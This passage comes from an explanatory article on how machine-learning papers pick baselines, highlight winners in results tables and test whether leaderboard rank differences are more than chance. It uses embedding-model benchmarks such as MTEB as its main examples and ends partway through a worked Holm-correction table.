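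Keyword search takes even less compute. LG uses BM25, a keyword search method, in the system that scores documents for its model's training, but the results table has no row for BM25. Such a row could fill only the retrieval and reranking columns, because BM25 doesn't produce embeddings to cluster or classify. Its retrieval score would still show how much an embedding model improves on keyword matching.

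Any inflation in the leaders' scores also carries over into the new table. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed three datasets from its training data because MTEB provides only test or development data for them. All three were in the original training data for BGE-en-ICL, the only outside model in the paper's main table. The paper's best model scored 69.56 and BGE-en-ICL 69.46, so the narrow lead may understate the new model's advantage. If the new model had also trained on those datasets, the inflation might cancel out, but both scores would still be too high.

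A published table also goes out of date as the leaderboard changes. LG's report is dated 2 September 2025, but its scores come from the leaderboard of 7 June. The Qwen3 embedding models, released in early June, are missing from its table.

### Luck among the leaders

A model's average score depends partly on its lasting strengths and partly on luck with the benchmark's tasks. A model with a very high score was probably both strong and lucky. On new tasks of the same kinds, it will probably still do well, but its score will tend to fall toward the average. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

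Let *r* be the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Then:

expected score on fresh tasks = field average + *r* × (old score − field average)

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the average model scores 65. A baseline picked for its score of 70 is 5 points above the average, so on fresh tasks it should be about 0.8 × 5 = 4 points above, at 69.

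This luck puts a new model at a disadvantage on the leaderboard's own tasks. If the new model's lasting strength is 5 points above the average, it will typically score 70 and tie with the baseline, although it is really about a point better.

On fresh tasks, the baseline loses the point it gained by luck. A new model with a lasting strength 4.5 points above the average would typically trail the baseline by half a point on the leaderboard and lead it by half a point on the fresh tasks. The comparison on fresh tasks is fair, but calling it a win over "the top model on the leaderboard" would overstate the new model's result, because the baseline's rank was partly luck and a stronger model could be a few rows further down.

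Luck can also raise the new model's score. If it scores 71 and comes from the same field, its expected score on fresh tasks is 69.8, and its expected lead over the baseline shrinks from 1 point to 0.8. A developer who submits the best of many versions should expect a larger drop.

Armstrong and colleagues considered a version of this problem, asking whether it is unfair to expect later papers to beat the top systems from a large competition when some of those systems came out on top by chance. They answered that later researchers had had years to do so, with the benefit of hindsight. Luck might explain why a few papers fell short, but it is a poor explanation for why papers kept falling short for a decade.

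Luck also affects the order of the leaders more than the order of the whole field, because their lasting strengths are closer together. With *r* at 0.8 and normally distributed scores, results on two equally large sets of tasks would have a correlation of 0.80 across all models. Now keep only the top tenth on the first set. The variance of their scores on that set is about 17% of the full field's, and the correlation drops to

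0.80 × √0.17 / √(1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.17) = 0.48.

A table of only the top models is therefore a much weaker guide to how those models would rank on other tasks than the full leaderboard is.

*MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) shows that a benchmark can reliably separate most pairs of models but few pairs with neighbouring ranks. Stekel tested 93 models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, then redrew the set of tasks at random many times. In 79% of all pairs, one model beat the other in more than 95% of the redrawn sets. Only about 3% of pairs with neighbouring ranks were that clear. The top six models were within 2 points of one another on a 100-point scale, and their order remained unresolved, so a table of just those six would have contained almost no reliable information about which was better.

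High ranks also don't always transfer to other benchmarks. Among 55 models on both Stekel's Portuguese leaderboard and the multilingual MTEB leaderboard, the rank correlation was 0.75. One model ranked third on the multilingual leaderboard and 49th on the Portuguese one. Differences in languages and tasks probably contributed to a drop that large. That model would be a poor choice as the only baseline for a new Portuguese model.

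### Four embedding reports from 2025

The table compares the main results in four reports: Google's *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the LG report, and *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of small models.

| Report | Baselines | Notable omissions | Missing or dropped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | Leading models on 10 March 2025, including Google's older Gecko models | Models below twelfth place | Code average covers 7 or 8 of 12 tasks |
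| Qwen3 Embedding | Prominent open and commercial models, including Alibaba's older gte-Qwen2 | Seed1.5-Embedding | Code averages cover 12 tasks for Qwen3 but 7 for Gemini |
| LGAI-Embedding | Ten leading models on 7 June 2025 | Qwen3-Embedding and all open models under a billion parameters | None |
| KaLM-Embedding-V2 | Fifteen models grouped by type and size, plus its predecessor | Gemini and Seed1.5-Embedding | No English scores for the two larger Qwen3 models |

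None of these tables includes a keyword method.

#### LG and Qwen3 on English

LG's model ranked second of eleven models by Mean (Task), with 74.12. Adding Qwen3-Embedding-8B (75.22) and Qwen3-Embedding-4B (74.60) would have moved it down to fourth by that measure, but only to third by Mean (TaskType). The LG report also highlights the model's second places in retrieval and semantic similarity. It would have ranked fourth in both, but would still have ranked first in summarization.

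Zhang and colleagues also left out a strong competing model. They wrote that their 4B and 8B models consistently outperformed the others, but ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding, which was on the leaderboard by 7 June, scores 74.76 on English, below the 8B model but above the 4B one. Their main claim about the 8B model still holds when Seed1.5-Embedding is included, but their claim about the 4B model does not.

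#### Gemini's runner-up

Lee and colleagues measured Gemini's lead over "the second-best model", which on English was Linq-Embed-Mistral. It was second by Borda count, but jasper_en_vision_language_v1, in third place, had a higher Mean (Task), 71.4 to 69.8. Gemini's lead looks very different against other rivals from the same table:

| Task type | Lead over Linq | Lead over jasper | Lead over the best rival on that type |
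|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | +7.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Clustering | +5.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Retrieval | +4.3 | +8.3 | +1.6 |

Gemini still had the best overall average, by 1.9 points. But jasper scored slightly higher on both classification and clustering, which the report presents as particular strengths of Gemini.

#### Code tasks with missing scores

The full MTEB code benchmark has 12 tasks, but the leaderboard in March 2025 showed only eight. Most of Gemini's leading rivals had no score for one of the eight, COIRCodeSearchNetRetrieval, so Lee and colleagues also gave an average without it. Gemini came first on that average with 74.7.

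Dropping a different task would have changed the result. The commercial model voyage-code-3 had scores for seven of the eight tasks, including COIRCodeSearchNetRetrieval, but not for code edit search, so it had no average in the table, even though it scored higher than Gemini on five of those seven tasks.

Zhang and colleagues later compared Qwen3-Embedding-8B's average of 80.68 over all 12 tasks with Gemini's average over seven. A note gives the source of Gemini's score but doesn't mention that it covers fewer tasks. The scores in the two reports allow a comparison on equal terms:

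| Tasks in the average | Gemini | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | voyage-code-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, without COIRCodeSearchNetRetrieval | 74.7 | 74.5 | incomplete |
| Seven, without code edit search | 74.6 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| All eight | 75.5 | 76.4 | incomplete |

Each row has a different leader. Qwen3 leads by 6 points in the published figures, but it trails by 0.2 on the seven tasks used for Gemini's figure and leads by 0.9 on all eight. Most of the published gap comes from the five extra tasks in Qwen3's average, on which the 8B model averages 89.3.

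When some results are missing, averaging only the tasks that every model has results for is better than comparing averages over different tasks. But those tasks depend on which models are in the table, so adding or removing one baseline can change which tasks count.

#### KaLM and comparisons by size

*KaLM-Embedding-V2* has the most informative selection of the four. It groups 18 models, including three versions of KaLM, by type and size, and marks the best scores only among those with under a billion parameters. The newest version, KaLM-Embedding-V2.5, scores 5.8 points higher than the first on the average of the Chinese and English benchmarks.

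That combined average still needs care because it leaves out Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has no score on the older English benchmark. V2.5 has the highest average in the table, 70.13. The 8B model scored 73.84 on Chinese, so it would need only 66.42 on English to match V2.5, and the 0.6B model in the same family scored 66.76. The 8B model would almost certainly have come first overall, but this wouldn't affect KaLM's claim to be the best of the small models.

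#### Baselines for a different question

A comparison table doesn't always need to include the top-ranked model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it helps to train several models on samples of the data and merge them. For that question, the most useful baseline was a model of the same size trained on the full data in the ordinary way. It scored 69.10, and the merged model scored 69.56.

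Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores about 5 points higher than either, but it was trained on far more data, so including it would not have shown whether merging helped. It would have helped readers choose a model to use. A report that claims both that a method helps and that the resulting model is a good choice needs to compare it with models trained on similar data and with higher-scoring models such as Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

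### Choosing datasets to suit a model

Researchers can also influence a comparison through their choice of datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by running 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looking for small subsets that would put each method near the top.

| Datasets in the comparison | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
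|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and six of the 13 methods came first on at least one of those combinations, so a researcher could have presented any of the six as the best. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

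These figures show what a determined author could do, but they don't measure how authors usually behave. Roque and colleagues also count an unlucky random choice as cherry-picking, because it can mislead readers just as much.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately bad method that deletes the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. On 20 hand-picked datasets, this method beat the standard one, which uses the whole series, but on the full archive it was clearly not an improvement. A reader who saw only the 20 results could not have told whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the scores.

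A fixed benchmark such as MTEB(eng, v2) removes much of this freedom because everyone uses the same tasks. But authors still choose which benchmarks to report, which tasks to drop when scores are missing, and which baselines to include. Taking the top ten models from a leaderboard on a stated date is better than choosing "prominent" models by hand, because readers can check the selection against a rule.

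### A procedure for choosing baselines

Authors can avoid most of these problems by choosing baselines as follows:

1. **Write down the rule before running the new model on the benchmark.** It should name the benchmark version, the average or rank that decides who leads, the date of the leaderboard, and what counts as a similar size. It should also say what to do about missing scores.
2. **Include the leader.** If different models lead on the overall average and on the task type the report emphasizes, include both.
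3. **Include the best model of similar size.** For a small model, this is often the comparison that matters most to users. A large model also needs a much smaller one beside it, so that readers can see what the extra size buys.
4. **Include a simple method**, such as BM25 for retrieval, and tune it properly. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each of their simple baselines on each dataset.
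5. **Include the predecessor**, even if it does better. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) introduced models that handle images as well as text, and compared them with Alibaba's older text-only models. The new 8B model scored 67.9 on multilingual text, below even the older 4B model's 69.5. A buyer who needs only text can see that the older model is the better choice.
6. **Check the leaderboard again before publication.** Add any model that now meets the rule, and keep the original baselines so that nobody can quietly remove an inconvenient one.

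The rule gives a much shorter table for LG's model with the scores above. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is both the leader and the best model of similar size. An older model also built on Mistral-7B can stand in for a predecessor.

| Role | Model | Mean (Task) | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | LGAI-Embedding-Preview | 74.12 | 66.18 |
| Leader and best of similar size | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.22 | 69.44 |
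| Much smaller model | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 70.70 | 61.83 |
| Older model on the same base | e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 67.97 | 57.62 |
| Keyword method | BM25 | not applicable | still to run |

LG's model is 1.1 points behind the leader, 3.4 ahead of a model less than a tenth of its size, and 6.2 ahead of the older model built on the same base. The published table has ten baselines, but of these three figures, readers could get only the 6.2-point lead from it.

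## Highlighting results in a table

Authors usually draw attention to the top results in a table by putting the best score in bold and underlining the second best. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), for example, does this for every combination of benchmark and number of training examples. Row order, colour and the number of decimal places also affect how people read a table.

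| Convention | What a reader may conclude | What it actually means |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | This model is the best at the task. | It has the highest score among the rows shown. |
| Underline | This model is a close second. | It has the second-highest score, however far behind. |
| Row order | The models run from best to worst. | The rows follow one rule, which may not match any score shown. |
| Colour | A darker cell means a much better score. | The score is nearer the top of that column's range. |
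| Decimals | The last digit means something. | The authors rounded at that digit. |
| Best open, small or zero-shot model | It is nearly as good as the overall leader. | It has the highest score among models that meet the condition. |

The middle column is a judgement, since surveys of reporting practice count what authors print and do not test what readers conclude.

### How bold type turns a small gap into a win

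The main results table by Enevoldsen and colleagues puts the best score in each column in bold, rounds to one decimal and has no error bars. Three of the eight task types on MTEB(Multilingual) have a winner by 0.1 points:

| Task type | Datasets | Score in bold | Runner-up | Change on one dataset that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilabel classification | 5 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct, 22.9 | GritLM-7B, 22.8 | 0.5 points |
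| Pair classification | 11 | multilingual-mpnet-base, 81.2 | e5-mistral-7b-instruct, 81.1 | 1.1 points |
| Clustering | 17 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct, 51.5 | e5-mistral-7b-instruct, 51.4 | 1.7 points |

When scores are rounded to one decimal place, a reported gap of 0.1 points could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2. A score with such a narrow lead gets the same bold type as multilingual-e5-large-instruct's score on ordinary classification, which is 3.1 points higher than GritLM-7B's.

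Multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth by Borda count and eighth by Mean (Task), but a reader who looks only at the bold scores will see it as a winner. On MTEB(Europe), e5-mistral-7b-instruct has the bold score for pair classification instead (91.2 to 90.7), and GritLM-7B has the one for multilabel classification (17.6 to 17.3). The best model may really be different there because the European benchmark covers fewer languages, or the gaps may just be noise, and bold type doesn't show which.

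Authors often put the best result in bold without testing whether chance could explain the difference. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% put the top method's results in bold. Only 13% of the papers on classifying images, and 10% of those on outlining structures in them, included a significance test to support their conclusions. The median gain in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set for classification had 500 images, so a typical gain meant about five more images classified correctly.

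Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the probability that the winning method was no better than the runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. A claim with a 90% chance of being true would still fall in the first group, so 86% is not the share of claims that were false. The researchers lacked the models' individual outputs, so they used other datasets to estimate how often two models get the same images right. Their conclusions held over a range of these estimates.

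Older surveys of language processing research found similar problems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that in 69% of the experiments with human ratings it examined from a 2019 conference, people rated 100 items or fewer, which is usually too few to reliably detect a small difference between models. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a survey of 769 papers, found that the share with significance tests peaked at 65% in 2011.

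Card and colleagues also studied papers that claimed improvements on GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark. They counted a result as a claim if it appeared in bold and was described as state of the art. Most of the papers reported no significance test. On SST-2, one of the GLUE tasks, the average claimed gain was 0.57 percentage points on 1,821 examples, or about ten more correct answers. Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the improvements reported on GLUE would have passed a significance test.

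### Many columns, many winners

A table with many columns gives every model many chances to win. Suppose five models are equally good, and chance alone decides the winner in each of eight independent columns. A given model has a 0.8 probability of missing the bold in one column, and 0.8⁸ = 0.17 of missing it in all eight. It therefore gets at least one bold score with probability

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83.

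Underlining second place as well raises a given model's chance of at least one highlight to 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. There is a 28% chance that one of the five models wins at least half of the columns.

Columns in real tables are rarely independent, because a model that does well at one type of task often does well at others. With five equal models and eight columns, each model still gets 1.6 bold scores on average, but the same model is more likely to get several of them. In the extreme case, one model wins all eight columns by luck, and a given model's chance of getting any bold score falls to 20%.

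The same reasoning applies to *LGAI-Embedding-Preview Technical Report*, which highlights its own model's first place in summarization and second places in retrieval, semantic similarity and pair classification. If all eleven models were equally good and the seven columns independent, a given model would have a 75% chance of placing in the top two at least once, but only about a 2% chance of doing so four or more times. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the four results taken together.

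It could still explain any one of them. LG's model scores 88.67 on pair classification, between NV-Embed-v2 at 88.69 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral at 88.59. This task type has only three datasets, so a change of 0.3 points on one dataset could move LG's model to first or third.

### Row order, colour and decimals

Readers usually expect the best model at the top. Enevoldsen and colleagues sort their rows by Borda count, so the mean scores do not fall steadily down the page. According to LG's caption, its table is also sorted by Borda rank, but LG's own model is in the last row, where new models are often placed. According to the paper's text, that model beats Seed1.5-Embedding, the model in the top row, on Borda rank. A reader who relied on the caption would think LG's model had come last.

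Colour can exaggerate small gaps. The Python library seqme can bold the best score in a table, underline the second best and shade cells along a gradient. It sets each shade by where the score falls between a minimum and a maximum. If these are the column's lowest and highest scores, every column uses the full range of shades, however close its scores are. In LG's comparison, reranking scores span 2.2 points and clustering scores span 13.2, so a model 2.2 points behind the leader would get the palest shade for reranking but would be only a sixth of the way down the scale for clustering.

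A rule for automatic highlighting must also specify whether higher or lower values are better. An example in the guide to Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models and data, colours the highest values light green. This suits accuracy, but in a column of error rates it would highlight the worst model. A rule can also highlight an empty cell. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper written by an AI system in which one step removed numbers from the results tables after another had written them, leaving one table with a dash in bold as the best value.

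Colour should not be the only signal, since some readers can't distinguish the shades. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends graphics that still work when printed in grey.

Extra decimals make it easy to name a winner. On Stekel's Portuguese leaderboard, Qwen3-Embedding-8B is second with 0.6704 and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B is third with 0.6701. Rounded to three decimals, they would tie. Stekel estimates that separating neighbouring models in the top six would take hundreds of tasks, but the benchmark has 22.

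### Best among the rows shown

Bold type in a results table marks the best score only among those printed there. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect results from 885 papers on graph learning, which deals with networks such as molecules and citation links. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly worse than a score already published for that method elsewhere. A new method's score can appear in bold because it beats such a score, even if the older method's best published result is better.

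The true share may be lower, because some of the matched scores may come from different test procedures, and Ritzert counted any difference as significant where neither score had a standard deviation. But many of the gaps were large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have moved the method at least halfway to the best recorded result for that dataset. The problem was less common on a benchmark whose organisers maintain a leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best scores.

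The same limit applies to claims in the text. In their abstract, Enevoldsen and colleagues call multilingual-e5-large-instruct the best-performing publicly available model. Their results show this only for the twelve models they tested, while the leaderboard supported more than 300 at the time.

Authors also have to choose how to highlight ties. GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct both score 63.8 on reranking in the same multilingual results. Software that compares the unrounded scores will probably bold only one of them, but if it compares the printed scores, it will bold both.

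Choosing which tied score to bold matters more when one of the tied models belongs to the people reporting the results. If LG had printed scores to one decimal place, its model and NV-Embed-v2 would both have shown 88.7 on pair classification. LG could then have bolded only its own score, and every number would still have been correct. It instead reported its model in second place. A table should bold all tied scores or none of them.

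### Category winners and "state of the art"

A leaderboard can also have separate winners for open models, small models or models with no known training on the test data. Stekel's results contain at least three possible headlines:

| Headline | Model | Overall rank | Points behind the leader, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | gemini-embedding-001 | 1 | 0 |
| Best open model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 2 | 1.2 |
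| Best open model under a billion parameters | embeddinggemma-300m | 13 | 3.3 |

These categories are useful to people who have to run a model on their own hardware or with little memory. But the "best open model" here leads KaLM by only 0.03 points out of 100, though the label suggests a clear win. A category label should come with the model's overall rank, its gap to the overall leader and the number of models in the category. For a zero-shot category, readers also need to know how the operator found out what data each model was trained on.

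An overall winner may be weak in one category. In Lee's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 36 models overall, largely because of its retrieval scores, but ten embedding models beat it on classification.

"State of the art" is even vaguer. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the phrase often appears in more than 30% of paper abstracts at major AI conferences. The count includes any mention, so some of those abstracts may be describing other people's models.

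Oh argues that readers may take the phrase to mean more than a higher average, and checks three of the things they may expect: that the winner leads by a meaningful amount relative to how much the gap varies between tasks, wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and stays ahead even if up to 20% of them are removed. Oh compared pairs of top models, usually the top 20, on ten leaderboards. In just over half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check. That share ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge benchmark to 75% on a forecasting benchmark.

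Failing one test doesn't make a ranking wrong. A model may have the best average because it is much better at a few tasks, and Oh accepts that averages help people find good models. The fragility rate also depends on the thresholds, and a model counts as fragile if it fails any of the three tests. The rate stayed high when Oh relaxed the thresholds one at a time. On the general knowledge test, it was highest among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim a new state of the art.

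*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a method is state of the art only relative to a dataset, metric, date and set of resources. It also argues that a leaderboard can normally show only that a model got a certain score and beat certain baselines under matched conditions, not why the model did better or whether the gain will carry over to real use.

Oh suggests using plainer wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", and reporting the share of tasks won and the size of the gain. For the Nvidia model described earlier, an accurate version would be "first by Borda count on MTEB(Multilingual, v2) on 21 October 2025, and second by Mean (Task)".

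### Other ways to show the results

A table can bold every model that a test can't distinguish from the best. *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) does this in one table, bolding a score if the 95% interval for its difference from the column's best includes zero. This keeps a tiny lead from looking like a win, but it requires results for every model on the same tasks. With little data, nearly every score may be bold, and a model with erratic results can qualify more easily than a consistent one. Two bold models may differ clearly from each other. Another table in the paper bolds only each column's highest score, so readers have to check each caption.

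**Printed intervals** show how uncertain each score is, but they take up space and are easy to misread. On Stekel's leaderboard, the interval is 0.606 to 0.753 for gemini-embedding-001 and 0.582 to 0.728 for seventh-placed voyage-context-3. These overlap widely, yet a test that compares the two models task by task detects a difference. Much of each interval's width comes from some tasks being harder than others for both models, which hardly affects the difference between their scores. The caption also has to explain what the interval covers. Under a reporting checklist reproduced in *Rollout Cards* (2026), authors should state the source of the variation, how they calculated it, and whether error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

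**Grouping the models into tiers** makes the table easy to read, but it creates sharp boundaries between models that may be almost equal. The number of tiers also depends on how strict the test is. For example, Stekel's 93 models form anywhere from 8 to 15 tiers.

**Rounding to fewer decimals** hides meaningless differences, but it also creates ties and makes recalculated averages and ranks inaccurate. Publishing the full scores in a separate file, as Stekel does, lets readers recalculate both accurately.

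**The caption should state the highlighting rule.** One or two sentences are enough to say which models the bold covers, how ties are handled, whether the differences were tested, and what determines the row order.

### One table before and after

Here are eight models from Stekel's leaderboard in the usual style, with italics in place of the underline:

| Rank | Model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
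| 1 | gemini-embedding-001 | **0.6820** |
| 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | *0.6704* |
| 3 | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 0.6701 |
| 4 | voyage-context-4 | 0.6676 |
| 5 | Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.6674 |
| 6 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.6621 |
| 7 | voyage-context-3 | 0.6571 |
| 13 | embeddinggemma-300m | 0.6490 |

The version below uses the same results, with scores out of 100:

| Group | Model | Mean score | Rank interval | Availability |
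|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading tier | gemini-embedding-001 | 68 | 1–5 | Closed |
| | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 67 | 1–11 | Open, 11.8 billion parameters |
| | Octen-Embedding-8B | 67 | 2–12 | Open, 7.6 billion |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 66 | 1–23 | Open, 4.0 billion |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 67 | 1–12 | Open, 7.6 billion |
| | voyage-context-4 | 67 | 1–16 | Closed |
| Below it | embeddinggemma-300m | 65 | 6–26 | Open, 0.3 billion |
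| | voyage-context-3 | 66 | 3–21 | Closed |

The table's caption could read: "Scores are averages over 22 tasks, rounded to whole points. Models are in alphabetical order within each group. A paired test does not detect a difference among the six leading models. The 95% rank intervals come from resampling the tasks 10,000 times."

The first table showed Qwen3-Embedding-4B only in sixth place. Someone who needs an open model can now see that it is in the leading tier, at about half the size of the 8B version.

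The new version also doesn't show that some of the six leading models are more likely to be the best than others. Gemini came first in 66% of the redrawn task sets, and the next most frequent winner in only 13%. Adding these percentages to the caption would help. The line between the groups could also mislead readers, because Qwen3-Embedding-4B and voyage-context-3 have the same rounded score but are on opposite sides of it.

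## Testing whether a difference in rank is more than chance

Whether a lead is more than chance depends on which parts of the comparison would change if it were repeated. On Stekel's Portuguese leaderboard, gemini-embedding-001 leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 1.2 points out of 100. That gap would barely change if someone ran both models again on the same tasks, but Qwen3 might well come out ahead on a different set of 22 Portuguese tasks.

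| Source of uncertainty | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Would the order hold with other questions from the same datasets? | Compare the models item by item, or redraw the items |
| Tasks | Would it hold with other datasets of the same kinds? | Redraw the tasks |
| Prompt or run | Would each model score the same with a reworded prompt or on a second run? | Repeat the test with several prompts or runs |
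| Voters | Would other visitors, with other prompts, prefer the same model? | Redraw the votes, or calculate a margin for each rating |

These sources of uncertainty can differ greatly in size. The smallest retrieval task in Stekel's benchmark has only 50 queries, so a model's score on it has a standard error of 3.5 points. Because it is one of 22 tasks, it adds only 0.16 points of uncertainty to the overall mean, while the choice of tasks adds about 3.9 points. An interval based on the items alone would be far too narrow for someone who plans to use the model on other data.

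Run-to-run variation is usually small for embedding models. When Stekel ran two of them on one classification task with three random seeds, each model's score was the same every time. Scores for language models and agents vary more. None of these checks covers the choice of average, which can change the ranking even when scores don't vary between runs.

### Comparing two models on the same items

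Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the differences between them:

1. For each item, subtract model B's score from model A's.
2. Average the differences.
3. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of items. This gives the standard error of the average.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. With a few hundred items, a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. With few items, the threshold is higher and comes from the t-distribution.

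Suppose two models answer 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 365 | 45 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 65 |

A gets 82% of the 500 questions right and B gets 78%. The difference between their scores is 1 on the 45 questions that only A gets right, −1 on the 25 that only B gets right, and 0 on the other 430. The average difference is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.372 and a standard error of 0.0166, so the average is 2.4 times its standard error. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

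Treating the same two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from −1.0 to 9.0, which includes zero, so the lead would no longer look reliable.

The test needs a score for every item, which retrieval tasks provide because each query has its own nDCG@10. A similarity task has only one correlation for the whole dataset, so the usual approach is to repeatedly resample its sentence pairs and recalculate the correlation for each sample.

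The same steps work with whole tasks in place of questions. Gemini beats Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 14 of Stekel's 22 tasks, and its average lead over all 22 is 1.15 points. The differences range from −12.1 to +12.3 points and have a standard deviation of 5.6, so the standard error is 1.2 and the ratio is 0.96. A gap this large would appear about a third of the time between equally good models. With the same average gap and spread, the ratio would reach 1.96 at about 90 tasks.

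### Redrawing the tasks

A paired test compares two models. A bootstrap over tasks shows how stable the whole ranking is:

1. List every model's score on every task.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with repetition, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the models' scores on a task together.
3. Average the scores on the drawn tasks and rank the models.
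4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often each model comes first. The middle 95% of a model's ranks is its bootstrap rank interval.

Here are three models' scores on four of Stekel's tasks:

| Task | gemini-embedding-001 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | voyage-context-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferBR (pair classification) | 83.9 | 90.8 | 81.1 |
| MedPT (clustering) | 79.2 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| FaqBacen (retrieval) | 75.3 | 70.5 | 80.6 |
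| PortuLex (classification) | 45.0 | 34.5 | 47.3 |
| **Mean** | **70.9** | **67.0** | **68.8** |

One possible draw has InferBR twice, MedPT once and FaqBacen once. Qwen3 comes first in that draw with 81.0, ahead of Gemini with 80.6. Another has FaqBacen twice, InferBR once and PortuLex once, and voyage-context-4 comes first with 72.4. With four tasks there are only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, so we can count them all. Gemini comes first in 161 (63%), voyage-context-4 in 70 (27%) and Qwen3 in 25 (10%).

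Four tasks are too few for a trustworthy result, but Gemini's share on the full benchmark was similar, at 66%. Stekel's rule requires one model to beat the other in more than 95% of the draws. Under that rule, Gemini is clearly ahead of 87 of the other 92 models, and the models fall into roughly a dozen tiers.

#### What a share of 66% means

Every draw comes from the observed scores, so a model that scored high by luck on the original tasks keeps much of that advantage in the redrawn ones. The 66% is therefore not the probability that Gemini is the best model.

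If two models are equally good, the one that happens to lead will stay ahead in between 50% and 100% of the draws. With normally distributed errors, every share in that range is equally likely, so the leader stays ahead in 75% of draws on average. A high share is therefore weaker evidence that the leader is better than it looks, though a leader with many close rivals would have a lower share than one with a single rival.

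The 95% rule behind Stekel's tiers will still separate two equally good models about one time in ten. If all 93 models were equally good, it would separate about 430 of the 4,278 pairs. Stekel found about 3,370 separations, so most must be real, but a tier boundary that rests on a single pair could easily be a mistake.

The bootstrap also treats the tasks as independent, but Stekel's 22 tasks come from only 17 collections of text. The ranking hardly changed when Stekel dropped four overlapping tasks, but overlap can still make the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole collections rather than individual tasks would correct for this.

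#### Leaders with more and less secure places

*UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 AI agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on 77 problems in the game engine Unity. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness led with 72.5%, but the top five were within 2 points of one another. The runner-up was only 0.7 points behind, so the leader would have lost first place if it had scored about 57 points lower on a single problem. It is therefore much safer to describe the leader as among the top five than as the best.

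Each agent attempted each problem once. The scores include luck in those attempts, so resampling the problems would capture it. But the variation due to the run can't be separated from the variation due to the problem with only one attempt per problem.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports a more secure leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept first place in 94% of random samples containing half of the benchmark's 899 items, and in 100% of samples containing 90% of them. The 100% is weaker evidence of a secure lead, because samples containing 90% of the items differ little from the full set. Scores vary only a third as much across those samples as in an ordinary bootstrap, whereas scores from half-size samples drawn without repetition vary about as much as in a bootstrap. The 94% is therefore the figure to compare with other leaderboards. However, it accounts only for the choice of questions,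 while Stekel's 66% accounts for the choice of datasets.

### Correcting for many comparisons

At a 5% significance threshold, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will show a "significant" difference by chance. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, so about two of those pairs would show one. With 93 such models, which form 4,278 pairs, more than 200 would.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set to 5%:

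1. Sort the *K* p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.)
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*K*, the next with 0.05/(*K* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the differences before that point count as significant.

Stekel compared the top ten Portuguese models in this way. Six of the 45 pairs had a p-value of 0.05 or less:

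| Pair | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-context-4 over voyage-3-large | about 0.001 | 0.05/45 = 0.00111 | Significant |
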